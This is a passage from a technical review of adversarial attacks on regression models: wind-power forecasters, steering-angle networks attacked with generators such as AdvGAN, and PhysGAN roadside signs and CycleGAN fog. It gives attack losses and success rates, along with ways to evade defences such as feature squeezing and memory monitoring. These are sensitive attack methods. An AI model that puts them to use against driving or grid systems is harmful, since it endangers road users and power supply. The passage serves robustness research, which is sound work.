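| Germany (CNN) | ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| | adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |

With ordinary training, the attack adds 2.4 points to the LSTM's error and 41 points to the CNN's. If every forecast for Germany had shifted by the full 10% that the power curve allows, the CNN's error could have risen to about 15% at most, so the rest of the increase has no physical counterpart.

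The noise attack draws 100 random perturbations for each input and keeps the most harmful one, yet it has almost no effect on either model. But it is a weak baseline for the CNN. If the largest of 42,500 normally distributed changes equals the budget, the typical change is about a quarter of the budget, while PGD can move every value by the full amount. Random changes of plus or minus 0.15 would be a fairer comparison, although most of their effects would still cancel out.

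Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference between the models. The linear calculation supports this. For a budget of 0.15 to move a forecast by 41 points, the CNN's sensitivities have to add up to about 2.7, an average of only 0.00006 for each of the 42,500 wind speeds. An attacker targeting the LSTM can change only the eight wind speeds in the forecast window.

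In a published example, the LSTM's forecast closely matched the attacker's target curve only at a budget of 3.0, about 10 m/s. The altered wind speeds often had a similar shape to the forecast. To make the model predict more power, the attacker had to raise the wind speeds in its input, just as a real turbine needs more wind to produce more power.

The LSTM and the CNN also differ in task, training data and number of inputs, and the attacker could not alter the 12 hours of measured power that the LSTM reads. The comparison therefore does not show that LSTMs are robust and CNNs are not.

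### A robustness score and its blind spots

To compare targeted and semi-targeted attacks, Heinrich and colleagues propose the total adversarial robustness score (TARS), which runs from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust). It combines two other scores:

PRS = min{ exp(1 − E_attacked / E_clean), 1 }

DRS = min{ exp(1 − D_clean / D_attacked), 1 }

TARS = 2 · PRS · DRS / (PRS + DRS)

E is the error against the true values, and D is the distance to the attacker's curve or band. The performance score (PRS) falls to 0.37 when the error doubles, and the deformation score (DRS) falls to 0.37 when the distance to the target halves. TARS is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is high only if both are high. A weighted version lets the user give one score more importance through a weight β.

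| Goal | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, adversarial | CNN, ordinary | CNN, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band 0–0.25 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Band 0.25–0.5 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Band 0.5–0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Band 0.75–1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Rising curve | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Falling curve | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Constant curve | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
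| Zigzag curve | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

The CNN with ordinary training fails on every goal, even the zigzag. The gap is far too large to be an artefact of the score, but smaller differences need more careful interpretation.

For the same added error, PRS is higher for models that were less accurate to begin with. An extra error of 5 points would give the LSTM, whose clean error is 12.90, a score of 0.68, but the CNN, whose clean error is 5.24, only 0.39. DRS is 1 whenever the clean forecast is already inside the attacker's band, because there is no distance left to reduce. This probably explains why the CNN's average DRS is 0.59 for the lowest band and at most 0.18 for the others, since German wind farms often produce less than a quarter of their capacity.

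The main problem with using TARS for an operating limit is that it doesn't measure whether the forecast crossed the limit. Suppose the upper limit is 0.75, the band is 0.75 to 1, and the true output is 0.30 in all eight hours. An attack that moves the forecast from 0.31 to 0.40 increases the error tenfold and gives a TARS of 0.0002, although the forecast is still far below the limit.

Now suppose the clean forecast is 0.60 in seven hours and 0.74 in the eighth, always 0.05 above the true output. An attack that adds 0.01 to each of the seven hours and 0.02 to the eighth raises the eighth to 0.76, over the limit. TARS is 0.86, as high as the LSTM's score for the constant curve. Plotting the share of forecasts over the limit at each budget, as suggested for the drowsiness models, would avoid both errors. Reporting accuracy and robustness separately also helps. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models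 Deployment-Ready?* (2025) does this in its attacks on six pretrained forecasting models, with one error measure for accuracy and one for robustness.

### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss:

min over θ of the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

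The inner maximisation is the untargeted attack. In each training iteration, Heinrich and colleagues ran PGD on every training example against the current weights, then updated the weights using only the altered examples. The perturbations must be recomputed each time because one that caused a large forecast error with the old weights may not do so with the new ones. With 100 attack steps per example, this takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as ordinary training.

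Adversarial training cut the CNN's error under attack from 46.18% to 7.77% and raised its clean error from 5.24% to 6.22%. It cut the LSTM's error under attack by 0.31 points and raised its clean error by 0.34. Adversarial training therefore lowers the CNN's average error if the model is under attack more than about 2.5% of the time, but the LSTM would have to be under attack more than half the time to benefit in the same way.

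The CNN was trained only against untargeted attacks, but its scores against targeted attacks also rose for every band and every curve. Some targeted attacks still succeeded on individual forecasts. All the tests used the same attack algorithm and budget as the training, and other attacks might succeed where these failed.

Part of the loss of accuracy may occur because the formula treats every altered wind speed as a false reading. The model learns to ignore changes of 0.5 m/s, although real changes of that size alter the power.

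### Repairing the input instead

Other defences clean the forecasting model's input and leave the model unchanged. Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Based Adversarial Attacks and Multi-Level Denoising Defenses*, attacked an LSTM that forecasts power for a single wind turbine. Their attack adds momentum to the iterative gradient method by making each step follow a running total of past gradients, which keeps the direction steadier. At their largest budget, 0.21, it raised the mean percentage error to 49.05%. They then trained an autoencoder on perturbations of five increasing sizes to turn altered inputs back into clean ones. This reduced the error under attack to 18.68% and added only 0.40 percentage points to the error on clean inputs. The attack targeted only the forecasting model, so an attacker who also knew the autoencoder might cause larger errors.

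In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) protect large pretrained models that forecast electricity demand, assuming that the operator cannot retrain them. The attacker wants to push forecasts outside operational tolerance bands. The defence flags suspicious inputs and smooths them using data from a similar clean period for the same customer. The repair removed up to 83% of the squared difference between attacked and clean inputs. Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average, within the 16 milliseconds that the researchers take as the limit for local control centres.

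### Have the differences between architectures held up?

Several other architectures that read weather maps share this weakness. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) tested the PGD attack from the wind study on a graph network and on FourCastNet, a global weather model. For temperature, the goal was to shift the forecasts at chosen places by 9 to 10 K. On FourCastNet, the total error relative to the target at those places was 0.69 with PGD, compared with 37.6 for the best of several random perturbations. The attack also disturbed forecasts elsewhere. For rainfall, PGD did little better than noise, with an error of 63.0 compared with 69.0. The budget was very loose, at 2.5 standard deviations, though the average perturbation was much smaller.

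*Forecasting Fails* (2025) attacked FourCastNet without limiting the size of the changes. The model hardly reacted to small random noise but was not robust to optimised changes. The German CNN showed the same pattern, but because the FourCastNet attack had no budget, its result is only weak evidence about small perturbations.

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, give stronger evidence that small changes can alter a forecast. They attacked GenCast, Google's weather model, which builds each forecast by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They require the changes to each weather variable to average zero and have a small standard deviation, instead of using an L∞ budget. They could make the model predict extreme events that would trigger warnings, or hide real ones, by altering 0.1% of the measurements. One of their example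 goals is to raise the lowest predicted wind speed in the London area, because if that value crosses a warning limit, the whole area does.

The LSTM's robustness is less certain. Min and colleagues report an error of 49%, which seems to contradict it, but their attack changed wind speeds by about 21%, compared with 5% for a change of 0.5 m/s in a 10 m/s wind. The power carried by wind grows with the cube of its speed, so wind that is 21% faster carries about 77% more power. Much of the shift in the forecast could therefore be a reasonable response to false wind data. Perturbations made on a different recurrent network still raised the LSTM's error to 33.82%, so the attacker does not need to know the model.

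*R²Energy* (2026) compares architectures under extreme weather, without an attacker. Simple recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, forecast wind and solar power better than transformers. But a convolutional network (CNN) also did well on wind, which casts doubt on the idea that convolution itself makes a model vulnerable. None of the attack studies tests an LSTM and a CNN on the same inputs with the same budget. Until one does, the number of inputs an attacker can change is a better guide to a forecasting model's vulnerability than its architecture.

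## Steering-angle models: generator networks that produce the perturbation

The attack on the wind forecasts took 100 gradient steps to find one perturbation and repeated the search for each new forecast. An attacker can instead train a generator network on many inputs until it outputs perturbations that shift the target model's prediction. Each new input then needs one forward pass through the generator and no gradients from the target model.

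Generator networks suit attacks on models that run continuously because they produce each perturbation quickly. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks on three models that predict a steering angle from each frame of a car's front camera. The optimisation attack added 0.10 to 0.24 seconds of computation per frame, and the generator added about 0.005 seconds. At 20 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 0.05 seconds, so the optimisation attack would fall behind.

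### The cost of training, and the first generators

Training a generator can take more computation than it saves. Suppose an attacker trains one for 60 passes through the 33,805 training frames in the driving data. That takes about 2 million gradient computations, enough to attack 20,000 frames directly with 100 steps each. The test set has only 5,614 frames, so attacking that set alone would take less computation without a generator. A generator makes sense when inputs keep arriving or when there is little time for each one.

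In *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017), Baluja and Fischer trained networks that turn an image into an adversarial example for a classifier. Their training loss has two terms:

β · (distance between g(x) and x) + (distance between f(g(x)) and the output the attacker wants)

Here g(x) is the changed image. Training keeps the weights of the target model f fixed and backpropagates through f to update the weights of the generator g. The coefficient β sets the balance between keeping the change small and fooling the target. On handwritten digits, one generator fooled the target classifier in 66.6% of cases with β = 0.010 and in 91.4% with β = 0.001, but the smaller β made the digits less faithful to the originals.

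### AdvGAN's three losses

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator and named the method AdvGAN. A discriminator is a network that learns to tell real data from artificial data. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), it trains in competition with a generator, which learns to produce data that the discriminator takes for real. AdvGAN was also built for classifiers. Its generator G outputs the perturbation, so δ = G(x), and its total loss is

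L = L_attack + α · L_GAN + β · L_size

The attack loss measures how far the target model's output on x + G(x) is from the class that the attacker wants. The second loss comes from the discriminator D, which outputs the probability that an input is real:

L_GAN = average of [ log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))) ]

Training changes the discriminator to raise this value and the generator to lower it. The third loss penalises any perturbation longer than a chosen bound B:

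L_size = average of max{0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − B}

(Xiao and colleagues write this bound as c, which has nothing to do with an operating limit.)

Training alternates between the two networks. The generator outputs a perturbation for each image in a batch (128 images in these experiments). A gradient step then trains the discriminator to tell the original images from the changed ones. Next, the changed images pass through the target model, and another gradient step adjusts the generator's weights to reduce the total loss. The target's weights never change. Training requires white-box access because it uses the target's gradients, but running the finished generator does not. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox".

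They also tested how much each loss contributes. On handwritten digits, with no pixel changing by more than 0.3, the full loss produced the chosen class in 98.3% of cases, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator and 86.2% with only the attack loss and a plain L2 penalty. It is odd that an extra requirement makes the attack more successful, because a generator trained without a discriminator could in theory find the same perturbations. The gain probably comes from steadier training and may not carry over to other data.

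The discriminator also checks less in regression than in classification. Xiao and colleagues train it on real images from the original class, so a changed picture of a cat still has to resemble a cat. Regression data have no classes, so the discriminator can only check that a changed input looks like some real input. A generator could pass that check by turning a straight road into a gentle bend. Steering would then be correct, and the shift in the model's prediction would not be an error. Giving the discriminator the true value along with the input might fix this, because it could then learn which inputs belong with which values.

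### Aiming at an operating limit

For a regression model with an upper limit c, a different attack loss can replace the one based on classes:

L_attack = average of max{0, c + m − f(x + δ)}

This derivation draws on AdvGAN and the penalty in the brain-signal attack, and no experiment has tested it. The loss falls as the prediction rises and reaches zero once the prediction exceeds the limit by a safety margin m.

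The brain-signal attack needed no margin because it checked each perturbation and kept only those that worked, but a generator makes a single attempt. Suppose the model's predictions on the perturbed inputs scatter around the target value with a standard deviation of 1 unit. With no margin, half of them fall short of the limit, while a margin of 2 units moves about 98% of them past it. In the linear example with three inputs, that margin increases the smallest L2 perturbation from 0.214 to 0.267.

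This loss has the same gradient with respect to the prediction whether the prediction is 1 unit below its target or 40. Inputs whose predictions cannot reach the limit within the perturbation budget therefore keep influencing the generator's weights throughout training, and they can worsen its results on the other inputs. The simplest solution is to leave these unreachable inputs out of the training data.

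Deng and colleagues adapted AdvGAN to regression differently. Their attack loss measures the difference between the new prediction and f(x) + Δ, where f(x) is the original prediction and Δ is the deviation they want. As in the brain-signal attack, the target depends on the original prediction, so the loss gives the generator no information about a fixed limit.

### Soft and hard bounds

AdvGAN's size loss is a soft bound, which penalizes perturbations longer than B but does not prevent them. In the linear example, the prediction has to rise from 92 to 100, and a perturbation of length r can raise it by at most 37.4r. Suppose B is 0.1 and the margin is zero. With β = 10, each unit of length beyond B adds 10 to the size loss but takes 37.4 off the attack loss. The total therefore keeps falling until the prediction reaches the limit at a length of 0.214, more than twice the bound. With β = 50,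 the perturbation stops at a length of 0.1, and the prediction reaches only 95.7.

A value of β that enforces the bound on one input may fail on another, because the sensitivities of a neural network vary. A hard bound avoids the problem:

δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

No change can then exceed ε, whatever the generator outputs. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to attack time-series classifiers. If each input had its own ε, the formula would keep each change within its sensor's tolerance. A separate clipping step is still needed to keep the changed input within its valid range. One of Baluja and Fischer's designs instead applies the tanh to the sum, outputting tanh(x + G(x)), which keeps every pixel between −1 and 1 but does not limit the change to ε.

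The tanh slows training when the change is near ±ε. If the generator outputs 2 for some input value, the change is already 96% of ε. The gradient there is only 7% of its strength at zero, so a value that has settled at the wrong limit moves back slowly.

After training, Baronov and colleagues replace tanh with the sign function, so every value changes by the full ε. This usually strengthens an attack on a classifier and stays within the L∞ budget. It can be wasteful when the goal is to push a prediction past an operating limit, because the perturbation is the same size whether the prediction must rise by 1 unit or 6.

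### When one perturbation works for every input

A universal perturbation is one fixed perturbation that the attacker adds to every input. Once computed, it needs no generator and takes almost no time to add. For a linear model, it is also the best attack within an L∞ budget, because the best perturbation, δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), is the same for every input.

In the three-input example with a budget of 0.1, the strongest perturbation is always +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, which raises every prediction by 6. A generator can at best find the same numbers, but it could still help by making smaller changes to inputs whose predictions start near the limit and by adjusting the perturbation where an input is close to the edge of its valid range.

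With a nonlinear model, a generator can raise the output more than the fixed perturbation can, but under L∞ only where the sensitivities change sign between test cases. Suppose the sensitivity to the first input is +30 for half of the test cases and −30 for the other half, so that the fixed perturbation raises the prediction by 6 in the first half and by nothing in the second. A generator that distinguishes the two kinds of case can raise it by 6 in both. If all the clean predictions are 5 units below the limit, the generator pushes every prediction past it, and the fixed perturbation pushes half of them past it.

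An engineer can estimate this advantage before training a generator. To a first approximation, the largest average rises are

universal perturbation: ε · sum over i of |average of gᵢ|

generator: ε · sum over i of the average of |gᵢ|

In the example, the two sums are 3 and 6. The universal perturbation's average of 3 comes from rises of 6 and 0, but it could also leave the first input unchanged and gain 3 each time. If the two sums are close for a sample of real inputs, a generator is hardly worth training.

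Baluja and Fischer trained a generator to alter photographs so that a classifier would label them as footballs. It learned a nearly universal perturbation, adding almost the same faint piece of a ball to the same corner of every photograph.

### Five attacks on three steering models

Deng and colleagues used a public dataset of road images from the online school Udacity. They scaled the steering angle to between −1 and 1 and reduced each image to 128 by 128 pixels. Their three convolutional networks were Epoch, an entry in a Udacity competition; DAVE-2, designed by Nvidia; and VGG16, an image classifier converted to regression by replacing its last layer. Their typical errors on the test frames were 0.096, 0.106 and 0.091, respectively. A model that always predicted zero would have had an error of 0.207, so the networks were useful but imprecise.

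An attack counted as successful if it moved the prediction more than 0.3 from the clean prediction, about three times the models' typical error. Deng and colleagues chose this threshold partly because a path drawn with that deviation clearly left the correct direction. They do not convert it into degrees.

Two of the five attacks search for a separate perturbation for each frame, one with five gradient-sign steps and the other with up to 100 steps of an optimiser. The third also uses an optimiser but builds a universal perturbation, starting from one frame and adjusting the result for each of the others in turn. The last two are AdvGAN and a version of it that outputs a universal perturbation. The table gives each attack's success rate when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. The last column averages the six results for perturbations used against a model they were not made for.

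| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, per frame | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% | not tested |
| Optimiser, per frame | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% | not tested |
| Optimiser, universal | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 8.7% |
| AdvGAN, per frame | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 0.7% |
| AdvGAN, universal | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 3.7% |

The gradient-sign attack succeeded in 36% of cases on average, and the other four attacks in 98%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the methods, but the perturbation budgets also differed. AdvGAN could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gradient-sign attack ran for five steps with a control parameter of 0.01. If 0.01 was the step size, it could change each pixel by at most 0.05. The comparison therefore does not show that a generator finds better perturbations than gradient steps within the same budget.

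The two optimiser attacks penalised the size of the perturbation but set no fixed limit on it. In a published example, the attack on a single frame shifted the prediction by 0.309, just enough to count as a success, while the universal perturbation shifted it by 0.716. AdvGAN shifted the same prediction by 0.407. The two larger shifts leave a safety margin, but they also suggest that a smaller perturbation would have been enough.

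The universal perturbations did about as well as those made for single frames. The linear calculation predicts this if the important sensitivities rarely change sign, although rates so close to 100% leave little room for differences. AdvGAN's perturbations resembled lane markings, which Deng and colleagues take as a sign that the generator learned which features control steering. But with pixel changes of up to 0.3, part of the model's response could be a reasonable reaction to what looks like another line on the road. Deng and colleagues did not ask people how they would steer when shown the changed images.

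Like the success rates of the brain-signal attack, these rates are based on how far the prediction shifts from the clean one, so they do not measure how often it crosses a fixed limit.

All of these attacks require malicious software in the car that can alter the images between the camera and the model. PhysGAN does not need this access because its generator designs roadside signs.

### What the low transfer rate implies

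Deng and colleagues tested perturbations from three attacks on other models, and across all three they succeeded in only 4% of cases. They conclude that perturbations transfer less well between regression models than between classifiers, perhaps because different regression models fit different surfaces to the same data. There is little evidence for such a general difference.

Generators for classifiers can also transfer badly. One that Baluja and Fischer trained on digit images fooled its target in 82.5% of cases but four other classifiers in only 8% to 29%. One of those four differed from the target only in its random starting weights, and the rate there was 16%. In regression, perturbations made on a different recurrent network still considerably worsened Min and colleagues' wind turbine forecasts.

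The measure of success may also hide partial transfer. A perturbation that shifts the second steering model's output by 0.29 counts as a failure, just like one that has no effect. Average shifts would show the difference, but Deng and colleagues report only success rates.

Deng and colleagues found that universal perturbations transferred better than those made for single frames. A perturbation for one frame can exploit quirks of one model's gradient at that point. One that has to work on thousands of frames probably relies more on features that other models also use. Deng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the optimiser's universal perturbation, that it distorts the image more. They also suggest that perturbations made on VGG16, the largest of the three models, transfer best, but this is based on a single result, a 30.0% success rate for the optimiser's universal perturbation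 against DAVE-2. For both versions of AdvGAN, perturbations made on VGG16 transferred less well than those made on DAVE-2.

An attacker can also train a generator so that its attacks transfer to other models. When Baluja and Fischer trained one generator against three classifiers at once, its success rate against two classifiers not used in training rose from 16% to 35% and from 29% to 64%.

A secret model is more vulnerable when an attacker can query it. Xiao and colleagues first trained a copy of a hidden classifier on its answers to ordinary images, then trained AdvGAN against the copy. On one network for small colour photographs, this attack succeeded in only 10.3% of cases. The success rate rose to 78.5% when they alternated between training the generator against the copy and updating the copy with the hidden classifier's answers to the generator's latest images. The copy had previously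 been accurate only on ordinary images, and the new queries corrected it on the perturbed images used in the attack.

The same procedure should work for regression if the copy learns to match the numbers the original model returns, though Xiao and colleagues tested only classifiers. Deng and colleagues advise manufacturers to keep a driving model's architecture and settings confidential. Their transfer results support this advice when an attacker can only guess at the model, but secrecy helps much less if the attacker can collect the model's predictions.

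### Four defences, and what the generators got past

Deng and colleagues tried four defences on the steering models. Adversarial training reduced the success of the gradient-sign attack on Epoch from 59.2% to as little as 39.3%. But AdvGAN still succeeded in 99.8% of cases on every model, even after they added its own examples to the training data. They had probably retrained the generator on the new model, since perturbations made for a different model hardly ever worked.

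That result is weak evidence about the strongest form of adversarial training. Deng and colleagues retrained each model on a dataset with attacked images added to it, whereas the wind study recomputed the perturbations against the current weights throughout training. A model trained on a fixed set of attacked examples learns to resist those perturbations, but an attacker can then look for new ones.

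Xiao and colleagues report much lower success for AdvGAN against classifiers with adversarial training, between 6% and 29%. However, their attacker did not know about the defence and generated the perturbations using the undefended model. Some of the defended models were trained on iterative attacks, although the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) criticises the tests on the grounds that the models had trained only on examples from the one-step gradient sign method. The attacker's ignorance of the defence is therefore the more serious limitation.

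The second defence, defensive distillation, trains a new model on the outputs and internal values of the old one, which smooths its gradients. It cut the gradient-sign attack's success on Epoch to about 10% and weakened the optimiser attack on single frames, but it had little effect on AdvGAN. Smoother gradients hinder an attacker who takes a few small steps more than an attacker who spends a long time training.

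The third defence looks for the extra computation that an attack causes on the car's own hardware. On Epoch, the two attacks that search separately for each frame raised graphics memory use by about 50%, while AdvGAN raised it by 4% and the universal perturbations by less than 1%. Generators are attractive because they are fast, which also makes them hard to detect this way.

Feature squeezing was the only defence that detected all five attacks to a useful degree. It makes a simplified copy of each frame, with fewer colours or slight smoothing, and flags the frame if the model's predictions on the two versions differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, it caught 78% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of clean frames. At 20 frames per second, that is an average of one false alarm per second. A threshold of 0.01 caught nearly every attack but flagged 40% of clean frames.

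Deng and colleagues left out a known attack that evades feature squeezing because it takes 20 to 30 seconds per image, even on small pictures of digits. A generator might shift that computation to training. Its loss would need one more term to keep the steering model's prediction on the attacked frame close to its prediction on the simplified version of that frame. The 78% detection rate applies to attackers who did not try to evade feature squeezing.

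### Newer generators, and a defence tested on regression

The main refinements of these generators since 2025 come from work on classifiers. *PAR-AdvGAN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) splits the perturbation into several steps, as PGD does. Feeding AdvGAN's output back into its generator makes the perturbation grow quickly, because each changed image serves as a new original. PAR-AdvGAN also gives the generator the original image, and it sets soft bounds on the size of each step and the total distance from the original by penalising both.

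Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers. Perturbations made for one network fooled seven others in 55.6% of cases on average, compared with 31.0% for AdvGAN at a similar perturbation size. But AdvGAN did better with another source network in the test with the largest perturbations, at 73.7% against 57.2%. These rates count any wrong class as a success, so they are not comparable with the 4% for steering models, where the prediction had to move by a set amount.

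PAR-AdvGAN produced 335 images per second on one network, compared with 176 for the one-step gradient sign method and 5.5 for PGD. The generator therefore kept its speed advantage despite the extra steps, although these figures exclude its training time.

GENADA, the 2026 method with the hard tanh bound, attacks classifiers that sort time series into two classes. Time series are closer to sensor data than photographs are, but the goal is still to reverse a label. Baronov and colleagues tested three datasets with three target models each. On average, the single-step generator changed the predicted class 71% of the time, compared with 48% for a one-step gradient attack and 80% for an iterative one. It beat the iterative attack in three of the nine combinations. These results favor the generator because they use the best of several generator designs for each combination.

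A variant of GENADA needs no gradients from the target while the generator trains. Baronov and colleagues first run the iterative attack on the training data and store the perturbations. The generator then learns to reproduce them by minimising the squared difference. This could suit a physics-based or commercial model from which an engineer can obtain a limited set of attacked examples. The squared difference is a poor measure for an operating limit, though, because it gives equal weight to errors in inputs that barely affect the output and errors in the most sensitive input. A generator can therefore reproduce the perturbations closely and still leave the prediction short of the limit.

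*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) used a learned generator for defence and tested it on regression and classification. The models are Bayesian neural networks, which use a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. To account for uncertainty about the attack, they train on perturbations drawn from a distribution rather than on one worst-case perturbation. In one version, a second network learns to produce that distribution. Half of each training batch is attacked and the rest is clean.

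The two regression datasets cover wine quality and building energy efficiency. The table gives the root mean square error on clean inputs and under 50-step PGD with an L2 budget of 2.

| Training | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.75 | 15.19 | 2.32 | 8.55 |
| Conventional adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 2.41 | 6.26 |
| Mixture of known attacks | 0.74 | 1.09 | 2.27 | 2.93 |
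| Learned generator | 0.79 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.71 |

The learned generator gave the best protection on the wine data, and the mixture of known attacks did better on the energy data. Both protected far better than conventional adversarial training, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because the conventional version trained only on one-step attacks, while the mixture included iterative ones.

The wine result is also weaker than it looks. Scores in this dataset run from 0 to 10, so an error of 15 means that many of the attacked predictions were off the scale, and a simple range check would have caught them. The scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 to 0.9, so a model that always predicted the average score would be immune to any perturbation and have an error not much above the defended model's 0.79. Some of the measured robustness may therefore reflect the defended model responding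 weakly to its inputs. The energy results are more convincing because the defended model kept its accuracy on clean data and still more than halved the error under attack.

Arce and colleagues tested their defended regression models only with gradient attacks. They did not train a new generator against the finished models, although that kind of attack got past adversarial training on the steering models.

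## Roadside signs and fog: changes limited by appearance instead of a norm

The steering attacks described so far alter pixels anywhere in the camera image and try to keep the change small. Two studies drop the size limit and instead require the altered scene to look natural. *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) trains a generator network to redraw a roadside advertisement. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) trains a generator to fill the scene with fog. Both use a discriminator to score how natural the result looks.

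### What a norm misses

A realistic image can mean one that looks the same as the original or one that a camera could plausibly have recorded. A foggy road looks different from a clear one but still looks like a photograph. In Machiraju and Balasubramanian's images, fog changes a typical pixel by about 55 brightness levels out of 255. Random noise with the same L2 norm would look like a camera fault. Nobody would notice a PGD perturbation of two levels per pixel, but a lens and sensor are very unlikely to produce that exact pattern.

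A small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change to look realistic. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue this for image classifiers in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. Their example photographs are still recognisable after a slight shift or rotation, although at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each have changed. They also altered about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits to mislead people, who then named the digit correctly only 3% of the time. They add that published attacks within the same limits may still be imperceptible, because most attacks do not try to mislead people.

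When an image is altered to fool a steering model, the correct steering angle must stay the same as for the original. Machiraju and Balasubramanian call this "task-perceptual similarity", meaning that a person doing the task would give the same answer for both images. Their fog meets this condition if a driver would turn the wheel equally far on the clear and the foggy road, which they assume but did not test.

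### How PhysGAN fits one sign to many frames

As a car approaches a sign, its camera views the sign from a new distance and angle in every frame, so a design that works in one frame may fail in the next. PhysGAN searches for one design that works throughout the approach, which is a kind of universal perturbation confined to the sign. In the seven test scenes, the sign covers less than 1% of the image at its smallest and up to 8% at its largest.

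The inputs are a clip of 20 video frames, a picture of the original sign and the positions of the sign's four corners in each frame. The target model's convolutional layers turn the clip into a list of features, and the generator turns those features into one picture of a sign. A perspective mapping stretches the picture to fit the corners in each frame. The target model predicts the steering angles for the original and altered clips, and backpropagation through all 20 frames updates the generator. Meanwhile, the discriminator learns to tell the new sign from the original.

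The total loss is L_GAN + λ · L_attack, with

L_attack = β · exp(−d / β)

Here d is the difference between the predictions for the two clips, such as the mean squared difference. The attack loss falls as d grows, but more and more slowly. At d = β, its slope is only 37% as steep as at d = 0, so β roughly sets how large the shift becomes before appearance dominates the training. The loss has no target angle and treats shifts to the left and right equally.

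Kong and colleagues say that the new sign should be close to the original in L2 norm, but their loss has no term for this. AdvGAN's loss did penalise perturbations whose L2 norm exceeded a chosen bound.

### Steering errors from the altered signs

The targets were Dave-2 and two models from the Udacity competition, Cg23 and Rambo, all rebuilt to read 20-frame clips instead of single images. Kong and colleagues inserted advertisements for the Apple Watch and McDonald's into the test scenes. The table converts their mean squared errors to typical errors in degrees and gives the range across the seven scenes.

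| Model | Original sign | One gradient step, sign only | PhysGAN | One gradient step, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | 1.0–2.1 | 1.8–4.0 | 8.2–12.2 | 10.2–14.7 |
| Cg23 | 1.5–2.1 | 4.8–7.8 | 6.8–10.6 | 9.5–14.3 |
| Rambo | 1.3–2.6 | 2.3–5.4 | 6.5–12.1 | 11.2–14.5 |

PhysGAN's effect is fairly close to that of an attack that can alter the whole image. Its advantage over the gradient step on the sign is harder to interpret, because that step used only the middle frame of each clip. Running PGD on the sign's pixels over all 20 frames would have been a fairer test of whether the generator is needed. The generator's speed doesn't help the attacker during the drive, because a printed sign doesn't change.

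The figures for the original sign also need checking. Dave-2 and Cg23 have identical results in five of the seven scenes, which is unlikely for two different models. In several entries the typical error is larger than the maximum error, which is impossible. The errors PhysGAN causes are so much larger that the main result probably still holds.

For the physical test, Kong and colleagues filmed a drive past a real sign on a straight road and trained Dave-2 and PhysGAN on the film. They then replaced the sign with the printed design and filmed the drive again. The Apple sign shifted the predictions by 7.2° on average and 13.6° at most, and the McDonald's sign by 4.8° on average and 19.2° at most. They describe 21.85° in the digital tests and 19.17° in the physical ones as shifts in the average steering angle, but in their tables each figure is the largest error in a single frame.

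The correct angle on a straight road is close to zero, so these errors are roughly the predicted angles. If the operating limit were 10° in either direction, the prediction would have exceeded it in seven of the 20 frames with the Apple sign and in four with the McDonald's sign. Nearly all of these frames come at the end of the approach, when the sign looks largest. The filmed approach covers 70 feet at 20 mph, which takes 2.4 seconds. If the frames are evenly spaced, the Apple sign keeps the prediction over the limit for less than a second.

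The Apple sign's steering errors were all in one direction and the McDonald's sign's were all in the other, although the loss did not require each sign's errors to share a direction. In a further test, a human driver at 5 mph copied the steering errors by hand. The car reached the kerb after 10 seconds, 1.5 metres off its path, compared with 0.47 metres with the original sign.

Attacks that can alter the whole image have since become stronger. *UniAda* (2026) finds a single pixel pattern for all frames that shifts the steering of one driving model by 29.2° on average in simulated videos.

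### Fog with a required deviation

Machiraju and Balasubramanian use CycleGAN, an image-translation network that learns from two unmatched sets of pictures, in this case about 3,700 frames of sunny driving and a similar number of photographs taken in fog around Zurich. One generator, φ, adds fog, and another removes it. Discriminators compare the outputs with real photographs from each set. A cycle loss also requires that adding fog and then removing it gives back the original picture, which discourages φ from redrawing the road.

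To turn φ into an attack on a steering model N, they add a second loss:

L_regress = θ − ‖N(φ(x)) − N(x)‖

total loss = (1 − α) · L_CycleGAN + α · L_regress

They set the minimum deviation θ to 0.5 radians, or about 29°, and α to 0.2. Raising α to 0.5 ruined the images.

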